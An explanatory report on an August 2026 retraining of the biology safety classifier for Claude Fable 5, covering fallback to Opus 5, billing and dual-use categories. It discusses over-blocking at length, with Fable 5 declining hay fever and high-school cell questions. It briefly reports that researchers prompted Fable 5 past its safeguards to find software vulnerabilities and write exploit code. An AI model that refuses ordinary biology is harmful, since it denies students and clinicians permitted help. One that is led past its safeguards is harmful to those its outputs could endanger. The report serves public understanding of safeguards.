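# Anthropic's August 2026 update to Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards

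## Claude Fable 5 and the hand-off to a weaker model

In early August 2026, Anthropic retrained the filter that had kept Claude Fable 5 from answering almost any question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's own testing, the change cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 hands to a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, by about 85%. Fable 5 still hands over requests involving virology, toxicology, molecular design and similar work, which could be used to make weapons as well as medicines.

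Fable 5 is a large language model, a system that writes text and code in reply to requests. When Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, it was the most capable model the company had made available to the public. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

On the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, according to Anthropic's launch post and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Which safeguards are lifted depends on the user. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for organizations that defend critical software, got the model without its cybersecurity checks. For biologists, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry checks but keep the cybersecurity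 checks.

So a test of what Mythos 5 can do in biology is also a test of what Fable 5 could do with its filter off. In the August update, Anthropic retrained the filter and gave the public access to more of what Fable 5 already knew, without teaching the model any new biology.

The filter is a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and stops the main model when it detects content Anthropic has decided to guard. Fable 5 has classifiers for offensive cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, for "distillation" (attempts to extract the model's abilities to train a competitor), and for a narrow set of tasks involved in building frontier language models. When a classifier stops Fable 5, the request can go to one of Anthropic's Opus models instead. Anthropic calls this hand-off a fallback.

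A false positive is a request that a classifier blocks even though the rules aren't meant to block it. The software engineer Addy Osmani ran into several before the update, including the question "What is a cell?" and code with a variable named DNA. A false negative is a request that the classifier lets through even though the rules are meant to stop it. Making a classifier stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and at launch Anthropic knowingly accepted a great many false positives in biology.

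The trade-off is hard because much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm, with no easy line between the two. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it is meant to stop. A vaccine lab and someone who intends harm can ask for help growing it in exactly the same words.

### A fallback, step by step

Suppose a user of the Claude app asks Fable 5 to tidy up a spreadsheet, and one of its tabs holds toxicity measurements for a set of compounds. The request could still trigger the classifiers even if the typed message doesn't mention biology, because they check everything the model reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, this includes uploaded files, web search results, Claude's memory of earlier conversations, and material from connectors, which link Claude to outside services.

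If the biology classifier fires on that tab, Fable 5 stops, either before it starts its answer or partway through. The app then re-runs the request on Opus 5 in the same conversation. (A request that triggers the cybersecurity classifier goes to an older model, Opus 4.8.) The app notifies the user that the model has switched and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it.

After that, the conversation stays on Opus. The user can go back to Fable 5 at any time through the model picker, but the spreadsheet is still part of the conversation and may set off the classifier again, so Anthropic advises editing the earlier message before retrying. One wrongly flagged file can therefore leave the rest of a long conversation on the weaker model, including questions unrelated to biology, until the user switches back.

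A hand-off to Opus 5 doesn't guarantee an answer, because Opus 5 has its own, though looser, safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has no fallback on biology, chemistry and life-science questions, and that its checks resemble those on Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this is because Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry the company most. If Opus 5 also blocks the request, the user can reword it and try again.

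Users can turn off automatic switching in the settings. This doesn't change the classifiers, but a blocked request then pauses the conversation. The user can either edit the message and retry it on Fable 5 or manually send the original to a less capable model.

### What developers have to set up

The hand-off is automatic only in Anthropic's own products. Businesses that build Claude into their software use the API (its programming interface), where no other model takes over after a block unless the developer has arranged for one. A blocked request returns a successful response rather than an error, according to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*. The response has the stop reason "refusal" and, for biology, the category "bio". It has no content if the block came before Fable 5 wrote anything.

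*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide from launch day, warned developers that every request must carry the fallback setting because no account-wide switch exists. It also pointed out that a "retry" button often builds its own request and can leave the setting out without warning. Resending the blocked request to Fable 5 doesn't help, because the offending content is still in the history. When several AI agents work in one session, only the agent that hit the block moves to Opus, while the others continue with Fable 5.

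Setup became simpler on 24 July, when Anthropic added a "default" mode in which the API picks the model that Anthropic recommends for the category of the block, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Developers can instead list up to three models, which the API tries in order. For about an hour after a conversation falls back, the API sends later requests that include the fallback setting straight to the fallback model, which avoids paying for an attempt that would probably fail again.

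This affects how to interpret complaints about Fable 5. Someone using the model through another company's product may get a refusal to a question that the Claude app would have passed to Opus. From the outside, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a strict classifier or a setting the developer forgot.

### Who pays for a blocked request

Anthropic charges API customers by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. At launch and at the time of the August update, customers paid nothing for requests blocked before any output. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for such requests in biology, distillation and frontier-model development, at the rates of the model that ran the request. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remain free.

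The current rules for a biology request are these:

- If the classifier blocks it before Fable 5 has written anything, the customer pays for the request at Fable 5's rates.
- If the block comes partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and for whatever Fable 5 had already written.
- If the request then falls back, the customer also pays for the Opus answer, at Opus rates. A credit covers the extra cost of loading the conversation into the second model's cache.

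At list prices, Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and Opus 5 costs $5. A blocked request with 100,000 tokens of attached documents costs about $1 for the Fable 5 attempt, which produces no answer, and about 50 cents more for Opus 5 to read the same documents. These figures exclude any caching discount and the cost of generating the answer.

Anthropic says the charge is meant to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. Somebody who probes the classifier with thousands of rewordings now pays for each failure. An honest biologist whose request is wrongly blocked also pays, but Anthropic says it charges only where false positives are few. Its two descriptions of "few" differ slightly, and neither gives a figure. The developer page refers to low *volumes* of false positives, and the help page for users refers to the lowest *rates*. A low volume could simply mean that few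 people ask about biology, while a low rate would mean that the classifier is seldom wrong when they do.

### From launch to update

| Date (2026) | Event |
| :--- | :--- |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Blocked biology requests go to Opus 4.8. |
| 12 June | The US government issues an export-control directive. Anthropic suspends both models for everyone. |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls. |
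| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide. |
| 24 July | Anthropic launches Opus 5, which replaces Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. |
| 6 August | The retrained biology classifier goes live in Anthropic's apps and on its own developer platform. |
| 7 August | Anthropic publishes its announcement of the change. |

The suspension was separate from the biology safeguards. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that a US official had confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

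According to Anthropic, the government ordered the suspension because of a cybersecurity concern, and neither of the company's accounts gives biology as a cause. Anthropic wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specifics. At the end of the month, it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic objected that weaker models already on the market could do the same, and argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a commercial product. It still trained a new cybersecurity classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that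 the classifier would flag more harmless coding requests than before.

On 24 July, Anthropic began sending biology requests blocked on Fable 5 to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, a change it announced in *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on all of Anthropic's life-science evaluations. Blocked biology questions therefore went to a stronger model about two weeks before the classifier began to block fewer of them, so any comparison of June with late August reflects both changes.

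Opus 5 came out about six weeks after Fable 5. The launch-day guide for developers names Opus 4.8 as the fallback, and so does the June help page that Constellation Research quoted at the time. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* mistakenly called Opus 5 an "older" model than Fable 5 and implied that it had received the blocked questions from the start.

Customers who use Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google or Microsoft were to get the August update's new classifier later than users of Anthropic's own apps and platform. So a false positive that a cloud customer reported in the days after the announcement may have come from the old classifier.

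## Why Anthropic blocked nearly all biology and how it narrowed the block

Earlier Claude models answered most biology questions because their classifiers blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological and chemical weapons. Fable 5 kept that block and added a much broader biology and chemistry classifier, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model.

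In its launch post, Anthropic gave two reasons for no longer relying on the narrow block alone. It worried about well-resourced groups trying to use its models for high-risk biological research, and the models had become better at real scientific tasks. A filter for questions about weapons does little to stop someone who presents dangerous work as ordinary research.

### The case for a broad block

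Anthropic made its argument partly in the launch post and partly in the August announcement. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and the result could be catastrophic.
2. Harmful and beneficial requests in biology often look alike, so only a precise classifier can tell them apart.
3. A precise classifier would take weeks or months longer to build.
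4. A broad classifier could go live at once, and people whose work has nothing to do with biology could use Fable 5 in the meantime.
5. Anthropic should therefore launch with almost all biology blocked, and narrow the block later.

The first premise depends on tests of what the model can do, which a later section covers, and on how likely such an attack is. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, goes through Anthropic's estimates in his review of the company's August risk report, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor tries to make a novel weapon much worse than Covid-19 at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that a finished weapon is then released at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the top of each range gives 1 in 500 per decade for each actor. Anthropic's high-end figure for the overall risk is 1 in 50 per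 decade, or about 0.2% a year, and it cites other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Mowshowitz thinks even the high-end figure is too low.

A small probability is enough for the argument if the harm is large. Anthropic says that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects the attacks it has in mind to be at least ten times as damaging. A 0.2% yearly chance of an attack ten times as damaging would mean about twice that expected damage. These figures cover the whole risk of such an attack, but the case for the launch block depends on how much an unfiltered Fable 5 would have added to that risk over a couple of months. The added risk must be much smaller and is far harder to estimate.

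The third premise held up well. Anthropic announced the retrained classifier on 7 August, 59 days after launch. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days because of the export-control order, so if Anthropic had held the model back until the new classifier was ready, the public would have lost about 40 days of use. It might have lost more, because the launch probably helped Anthropic narrow the block. Users reported wrongly blocked requests, and Anthropic keeps 30 days of Fable 5 traffic partly to find false positives.

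Anthropic hasn't explained why it couldn't have launched with a broad classifier that blocked laboratory work but allowed school biology and common illnesses. It compares only a very broad classifier, which blocked almost all biology and could be used at once, with a precise one that it would have to wait for. In the system card, Anthropic says only that it put robustness and coverage first so that it could launch sooner, and would work on precision afterwards.

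Anthropic may have blocked so much biology partly because users could see the block from the start. If users can see every block, they can work out roughly where the line is, so the developer has to draw it further out. This argument arose over another of Fable 5's safeguards. At launch, Anthropic weakened the model's help with building frontier language models without telling the user, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a furious reaction, and warned that a visible safeguard would mean more false positives.

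Anthropic made a similar choice in September, when it gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin on cybersecurity because the new model was more capable there. It said it was still working on the classifiers' false positives. If every stronger model starts with a wide block, "temporary" over-blocking could become a regular part of each launch.

### Who bore the cost

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That figure is an average across all sessions, so it is a poor guide to how often fallback affected someone who mostly asks about biology. The obvious objection to the launch block is that it restricted patients, students and clinicians because of a risk that had nothing to do with them.

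The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026), described tests by the technology publication The Verge two days after launch. Fable 5 declined to explain what causes hay fever, how asthma drugs work or how bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. It also declined high-school-level questions about the cell membrane and mitochondria. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had to be conservative to release the model safely.

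Mowshowitz argues that people making such complaints were comparing Fable 5 with the wrong thing. "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos," he writes. "The alternative is Opus." Critics imagined a Fable 5 that fell back to Opus in 1% of cases instead of 5%. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would not have released Fable 5 in June without the stricter safeguards, so users would have had Opus 100% of the time.

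This is a good reply to the complaint that the launch left users worse off. A student who asked Fable 5 about mitochondria got an answer from Opus 4.8, the best Claude model available to the public the day before the launch. Fable 5 would have added little on a question that simple. In The Verge's tests, Opus 4.8 gave a full answer nearly every time Fable 5 declined.

It is a weaker reply to anyone who says the block was wider than it needed to be, and Mowshowitz agrees with them. He calls the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad. He accepts that a lot of mistakes are unavoidable when attackers can keep trying, "but not to the extent we are seeing". (He writes "false negatives" there, but he must mean false positives.)

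The block also affected some people more than others. A clinician working through a complicated case has more use for the stronger model than a student who wants a definition, and switching models halfway through a long piece of work is worse than switching for a single question. Constantin (2026) reported in The Next Web that harmless requests had stopped some users' sessions in the middle of a task. If developers hadn't set up a fallback, their users got no answer at all, not even one from Opus.

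So the argument justifies launching with a broad block, but it justifies blocking questions about hay fever only as a problem Anthropic hadn't yet had time to fix.

### How Anthropic retrained the classifier

Anthropic described the retraining steps in a couple of sentences in its August announcement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by Anthropic researchers, explains the general method in more detail. Anthropic may have built Fable 5's classifier differently in some respects, but the order of the steps is the same.

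Anthropic began with the classifier's constitution, the written rules for which content is safeguarded and which is allowed. It spent several weeks rewriting these rules, and described benign uses in detail so that the classifier wouldn't flag them. In the 2025 paper's sample rules on chemical weapons, the harmless categories include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, while the harmful ones include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues say that specifying permitted content is essential to keep a classifier from refusing too much. A classifier trained on many examples of dangerous chemistry and few harmless ones may well flag chemistry in general.

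Anthropic then asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the new rules. The announcement doesn't name the experts or describe their objections.

The next step was new training data. In the 2025 method, researchers give the constitution to a language model that has not been trained to refuse, and it writes requests covering every category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. The researchers then translate and rephrase these examples to make them more varied, and add ordinary harmless requests to teach the classifier what normal use looks like. Because a model writes most of the examples, Anthropic can turn a change to the rules into a new training set fairly quickly, without having to collect and label thousands of real conversations about, say, blood tests.

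Anthropic retrained the classifier on the new data, then checked whether it allowed a wider range of benign uses and would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research. The company gave no number for "generally."

### Earlier classifiers built the same way

Anthropic had narrowed an overly broad classifier before. Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that put robustness above everything else, and it refused about 44% of traffic on the Claude app, too much for a commercial product. They then greatly expanded the list of harmless content, made the training data more varied and reset the thresholds at which the classifier blocks. Under the same rules on what to forbid, the improved method wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic.

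They also trained a version whose rules covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It increased the computation needed to answer requests by 23.7%.

A successor followed in 2026. It screens every conversation with a check that needs very little computation and sends only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. The first check can flag conversations readily because a false alarm leads to a closer look instead of a refusal. Over a month of traffic on the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. That is 87% below the earlier version's 0.38%, and the system added only about 1% to the computation required. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the same system, reports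 that it needs one-fortieth as much computation as the simpler design the team started from.

| Classifier | Effect on ordinary users | Added computing cost |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 2025 prototype | About 44% of traffic refused | Not given here |
| 2025, improved method, same rules | About 1.74% of traffic wrongly blocked | Not given here |
| 2025, chemical weapons only | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% |
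| 2026 successor | 0.05% of harmless queries refused | About 1% |

These figures make it believable that Anthropic could greatly narrow a crude classifier in two months, but they don't show how precise Fable 5's classifier can become. The earlier systems had to distinguish questions about weapons, which are rare and fairly distinctive, from everything else people ask. Fable 5's classifier also has to stop dual-use research, which looks much more like ordinary biology. Even in 2025, false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole.

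### The boundary diagram

Anthropic illustrated the August change with a diagram that arranges biology requests from left to right: clearly benign (dark green), very likely benign (light green), dual-use (orange) and clearly harmful (red). A vertical line marks the classifier's boundary. Fable 5 answers requests to the left of the line and hands off those to the right.

The launch boundary, A, is far to the left. The new boundary, B, is further to the right, so many more of the green requests get through, but it still stops short of the orange. The light green strip between the boundary and the dual-use requests is the safety margin, where the classifier blocks requests that are very probably harmless. The margin was very wide at launch, and Anthropic narrowed it in August.

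Anthropic's fullest explanation of why it wants a margin is from June and is about cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, a wider margin means the classifiers miss fewer harmful requests. The margin also works as a buffer, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that was probably harmless anyway.

By the same reasoning, a narrower margin should have a drawback, because a small mistake by the classifier ends up closer to the dual-use requests. The August diagram doesn't show this, because it arranges requests by how dangerous they really are, and the line moves only through the green area. In practice, the classifier can only estimate how dangerous a request is, and it will rate some dangerous requests as harmless.

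### Moving the threshold or telling requests apart

A classifier of this kind scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. Developers can make it block fewer harmless requests in two quite different ways.

One way to narrow the block is to raise the threshold. This takes no retraining, but it lets through every request that scores between the old and new thresholds, including any harmful ones. The other is to train a classifier that gives harmless requests lower scores and harmful requests higher ones. The developer can then allow more harmless requests without letting through more harmful ones.

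Suppose the classifier scores a student's question about how flu viruses enter cells at 40 out of 100 and a disguised request for help with a weapon at 45. It would block both with a threshold of 20 and allow both with a threshold of 50. If a retrained classifier scored the student's question at 10 and the weapons request at 70, a threshold of 50 would allow the question and block the weapons request.

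The next table also uses invented numbers. Suppose people send 10,000 biology requests, of which 9,900 are harmless and 100 are ones the rules are meant to block.

| Invented example | Harmless requests blocked | Guarded requests blocked | Guarded requests missed | Total hand-offs |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Launch classifier | 6,000 | 99 | 1 | 6,099 |
| Same classifier, higher threshold | 825 | 90 | 10 | 915 |
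| Retrained classifier, better separation | 816 | 99 | 1 | 915 |

Hand-offs fall by 85% in both lower rows, so neither a user nor someone who only counted hand-offs would notice a difference between them. But the higher threshold lets through ten times as many of the requests the classifier is meant to stop.

Anthropic says it did the second thing, and that the classifier "has become better at discerning subtle differences between benign and dual-use queries". In support, it published the 85% figure, the diagram (which has no scale) and a statement that the new classifier still generally triggers where it should. It gave no false-negative rate for either classifier, and, as the example shows, the 85% figure alone isn't enough to confirm its claim.

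Part of the fall may also come simply from a change in which questions the classifier is supposed to block. Anthropic meant to block almost all biology at launch, so a classifier that stopped a question about cell membranes was working more or less as intended. If the new constitution lists such questions as allowed, a classifier trained on it will let them through, even if it is no better than the old one at hard cases.

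Anthropic's researchers have published the right kind of evidence before. Sharma and colleagues held the rate of false positives under a fixed limit and measured how many harmful requests different classifiers caught. Larger classifiers and those with more training data caught more, which means they were better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic could do the same for Fable 5 by running the June and August classifiers on the same set of harmful and dual-use requests and reporting what share each one caught. Those two percentages probably wouldn't help an attacker much.

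Even without them, Anthropic's claim is plausible for most of the requests it stopped blocking. The launch block caught so much everyday biology that the company could probably have cut fallbacks steeply without unblocking anything close to dangerous, and any classifier should easily distinguish hay fever from weapons research. Requests close to the dual-use line, such as a doctor's detailed question about how a dangerous pathogen spreads, are harder to classify. There are probably few of these compared with questions about symptoms and lab results, so the new classifier could handle them badly without changing the 85% figure much.

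## Which biology questions Fable 5 answers and which it hands off

Since the August update, Fable 5 should answer everyday biology questions itself and hand questions about dual-use research to Opus 5. Anthropic separately forbids weapons work on all its models. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's August announcement, its Fable 5 help page and its rules for users.

| Group | Examples Anthropic gives | What happens |
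| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Answered by Fable 5 | Interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms, learning about biology, clinical tasks | Fable 5 answers, apart from some false positives |
| Handed to Opus 5 | Virology, toxicology, drug design, molecular design | Opus 5 answers, unless its own safeguards stop it |
| Prohibited on every model | Designing, making, acquiring or deploying biological or chemical weapons | The user breaks Anthropic's rules and may lose access |

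Anthropic promised "far fewer" fallbacks on everyday health questions, but it expects some harmless requests to still fall within the safety margin. It also promised healthcare professionals "more support" on clinical tasks but didn't list the tasks.

### A block is not a ban

Software decides whether Fable 5 hands off each request, and that decision is separate from the rules on what people may use Claude for. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits anyone from using any Claude model to work on biological or chemical weapons, their precursors or the means of delivering them. The ban also covers altering a biological or chemical agent's lethality, its ability to spread or its resistance to medical treatment.

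Anthropic may warn, limit or suspend anyone it suspects of breaking these rules, but it says that being blocked isn't itself a violation, so a virologist whose questions go to Opus 5 all day has done nothing wrong. Using Claude to work on a weapon breaks the rules even if no classifier fires.

Anthropic's restrictions apply to "every model" and every user, except that Anthropic reserves the right to adjust them in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

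A request for help with a weapon can still reach Opus 5. Anthropic's August diagram shows Fable 5 handing off clearly harmful requests as well as dual-use ones. Fable 5 also runs the older, narrower weapons filter, which may block some requests outright. But when Fable 5 hands off a harmful request, Opus 5's own safeguards have to stop it.

### What Opus 5's own safeguards stop

Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 have the same level of protection, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic first used ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 and described the limits on answers as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks in developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a report that the Florida radio station WDBO quoted in September 2026, Anthropic said the safeguards on its earlier models were mostly meant to keep novices from re-creating known bioweapons.

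In its system card for Opus 5, Anthropic lists the main parts of the package:

- Classifiers check conversations in real time. In chemistry, they block "high-priority non-dual-use chemical weapons content", and Anthropic also monitors for chemical risks.
- A bug bounty rewards people who find ways past the safeguards. Anthropic also gathers intelligence on threats and prepares rapid responses to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safeguards.
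- Anthropic controls who can get exemptions from the classifiers, and it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft.

Opus 5 can also decline a request that no classifier has flagged, because Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests. In Anthropic's single-message tests, Opus 5 usually responded safely to harmful requests and rarely refused harmless ones.

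Anthropic sets these protections by comparing each model with two capability thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the few experts whose skills a team would need to develop a novel weapon of either kind. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

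Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with safeguards lifted, but called its judgment on CB-2 "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It added Fable 5's broad classifier because of that doubt. The older filter catches work involving known weapons, and research toward a novel weapon may not involve any.

Anthropic tells users to expect a helpful answer from Opus 5 for most legitimate requests that Fable 5 hands off.

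### All dual-use requests, or a large fraction of them

Anthropic's descriptions of the second row of the table differ. In the August announcement, Anthropic writes that Fable 5 "still falls back to Opus 5 for requests we consider dual-use". Taken literally, that means all such requests, so if Fable 5 answers a question, either Anthropic doesn't consider it dual-use or the classifier has made a mistake.

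Anthropic's help page says the classifiers are intended to hand over "a large fraction" of the biology queries the company considers dual-use. The phrase seems to describe Anthropic's aim, not just how well the classifiers achieve it, which would mean Anthropic lets Fable 5 answer some dual-use questions on purpose. But the wording may only be meant to avoid promising that every such request will switch models.

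The help page is probably more accurate about what users will see, since no classifier catches everything. But "a large fraction" could mean 60% or 99%, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone worried about misuse.

In the announcement, Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, while on the help page it only recommends against using the model for that work. A biologist who tries it anyway may get one answer from Fable 5 and the next from Opus 5, so an answer from Fable 5 doesn't show that the whole project is permitted.

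Anthropic used a third description when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Made with Fable 5.1* says that queries "related to research and development in the life sciences" still go to Anthropic's Opus models. This is broader than "dual-use" because it includes research such as a study of how bees navigate, which hardly anyone would call dual-use. Anthropic probably doesn't mean to hand off every question about bees, but the wording gives researchers reason to expect it.

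### Chemistry

Anthropic has explained much less about chemistry. At launch, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. In August it announced a change to the biology safeguards but did not mention whether Fable 5 would also answer harmless chemistry questions more often.

The classifier can still block chemistry requests. On its help page, Anthropic says Opus 5 takes over blocked requests in "biology, chemistry, and life sciences". It also lists toxicology, drug design and molecular design as dual-use biology, and all three involve a lot of chemistry. Developers don't get a separate label for blocked chemistry requests. The closest of the five named categories is "bio", which Anthropic defines as a request that could enable biological harm, "such as dangerous lab methods".

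Fable 5 probably now answers school chemistry questions, such as how to balance an equation, because the same classifier covers biology and chemistry. This is an inference, and nothing in the announcement confirms it.

It is easier to predict what happens to a chemistry request that reaches Opus 5. The classifiers there block chemical weapons content that has no dual use, so a question about storing a poisonous industrial chemical should get through, since factories need that information.

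### Why the topic doesn't settle it

Anthropic gives two examples that show why filtering requests by subject, such as "virology" or "toxicology," doesn't work.

The first is live vaccines. A vaccine lab and an attacker both have to grow the pathogen, but the lab later weakens it so that it is safe to give to people.

Even that difference is hard to put into a rule. Anthropic's Usage Policy prohibits users from modifying biological agents to "adjust or optimize" their virulence, and weakening a virus adjusts its virulence. The rule appears under a heading about weapons, so Anthropic almost certainly doesn't mean to ban vaccine research. But a classifier that applied the sentence without the heading would still block it.

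Anthropic's other example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash. Anthropic introduces both examples by saying that researchers sometimes have to produce the thing that causes a disease. That is true of vaccines, where the dangerous material is a step toward making the product. It doesn't really fit captopril, because the venom lowers blood pressure, which is the effect the drug's developers wanted.

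Fable 5 would probably answer a pharmacology student who asks how research on snake venom led to the drug captopril. If someone asks how to isolate the parts of a venom that lower blood pressure most, it would probably hand the question to Opus 5, because only this question asks for a method. A filter that matched words would have trouble separating the two, since both mention venom, toxins and blood pressure.

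A dangerous request can also avoid alarming words. Anthropic argues that capable attackers exist, citing the US Intelligence Community's 2026 *Annual Threat Assessment*, which concluded that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. A trained scientist in such a program could split the work into steps and describe each one in ordinary lab terms.

If the topic isn't enough to decide and the classifier can't verify a user's purpose, it has to judge a question largely by what the answer would enable someone to do. Anthropic's examples mostly fit this. Explaining a lab result or teaching biology helps a person understand something, while designing a molecule helps a person make something. The classifier's decision therefore seems to depend more on the activity than the subject, although Anthropic has never described it that way. Clinical tasks are the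 main exception, since Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help with treating patients even though that is also a practical activity.

### Some borderline requests

Anthropic hasn't published a list of sample questions with the result for each, so the table applies Anthropic's categories to a few harmless requests. "Stated" means that Anthropic names the category, but individual requests in it may get a different result.

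| Request | Expected result | Basis |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A patient asks what a high potassium reading means | Fable 5 answers | Stated: lab results |
| A student asks how viruses replicate | Fable 5 answers | Inferred: both teaching and virology apply |
| A nurse asks how to treat an overdose | Fable 5 answers | Inferred: both clinical tasks and toxicology apply |
| A chemist asks for a new binding protein | Fable 5 hands off to Opus 5 | Stated: molecular design |
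| A vaccine lab asks how to grow a virus | Fable 5 hands off to Opus 5 | Stated: virology |
| Opus 5 then answers the vaccine lab | Depends on the virus and the details | Inferred from Opus 5's safeguards |

The student's question about the general life cycle of a virus is virology, but Fable 5 most likely answers it. Introductory textbooks cover the topic, and the announcement lists "learning about biology in an educational context" as something Fable 5 should now handle. If the student then asked which mutations would help a particular virus infect a new species, a hand-off would be much more likely, even if the question came from a homework sheet. The classifier can't check whether someone who claims to be a student is one.

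The nurse's question is harder to classify, because treating an overdose involves both clinical care and toxicology. The symptoms, antidote and monitoring are all ordinary medicine, and Anthropic probably included emergency treatment among the benign uses in the classifier's rules. A question about what dose of a drug is lethal and how long the drug stays detectable would be more likely to trigger the classifier, although nurses and doctors sometimes need to know that too.

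A false positive would matter most in hospital software without a fallback, where a nurse would get no answer during an emergency.

A separate set of rules applies to the nurse, whichever model answers. Anthropic treats diagnosing a condition or recommending a dose for an individual as high-risk advice. A qualified person has to review it before anyone relies on it, and the patient has to be told that AI was involved. General information about how a treatment works is exempt, and so is explaining a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. Explaining what a potassium test measures is exempt too, but a company that used Fable 5 to diagnose patients from their lab results would need a qualified reviewer.

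The chemist's request is the clearest of the three. A binding protein, or binder, attaches to a chosen target in the body, for example to block it. Anthropic describes designing one as the first step in developing many common kinds of drug, so the request involves both molecular design and drug development. Requests with a medical purpose can still contain worrying terms. For example, one target in Anthropic's own binder tests was a protein from the Nipah virus, which is often fatal in humans. Anthropic ran those tests with Mythos 5.1, not the public Fable 5.1.

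The hand-off could put the chemist at a serious disadvantage. Before it released Opus 5, Anthropic had Mythos 5 and an early version of Opus 5 each plan and carry out a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 binders for GDF-8, a protein that regulates muscle. The binders had to bind GDF-8 without binding GDF-11, a nearly identical protein.

Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran Opus 5 twice, at different effort settings, and it got stuck checking its own work both times. One run produced 17 unranked designs after Opus 5 stopped trying to tell the two proteins apart. The other produced no designs, and Opus 5 gave no output for the last eight hours.

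Three runs are far too few to estimate how often Opus 5 fails at this kind of job, and the released version may do better. But the result suggests a hand-off matters most on long projects. A chemist with one question about how binders work would probably notice little difference.

### When the same question gets a different result

Two people can type the same question and get answers from different models, because the classifiers also check files and web search results, as in the spreadsheet example in the first section. Suppose the student asks how viruses replicate and Claude searches the web before answering. If the search returns a lab protocol for growing a virus, the protocol could trigger a block that the question alone would not have.

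Anthropic says it is using "a range of account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests on Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5. It doesn't name the signals, and doesn't mention them on the help page for Fable 5. Vetted life scientists can apply for looser safeguards through a separate program.

For a while, the result also depended on where a customer bought access. Anthropic's own apps and developer platform got the new classifier first, and Anthropic's help page names four other services that were to follow:

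- Amazon Bedrock
- Claude Platform on AWS, which has nearly the same name as Anthropic's own platform but got the update later
- Google Cloud Vertex AI
- Microsoft Foundry

In late October, the help page still listed all four as "to follow", with no dates, though Anthropic may just not have updated it. Fable 5.1 had been available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft since 1 September, and Anthropic said the more precise biology safeguards covered both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5. Cloud customers who switched to Fable 5.1 therefore probably got the new classifier, but those who stayed on Fable 5 may have kept the old one for longer.

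## What Anthropic's own fallback counts show

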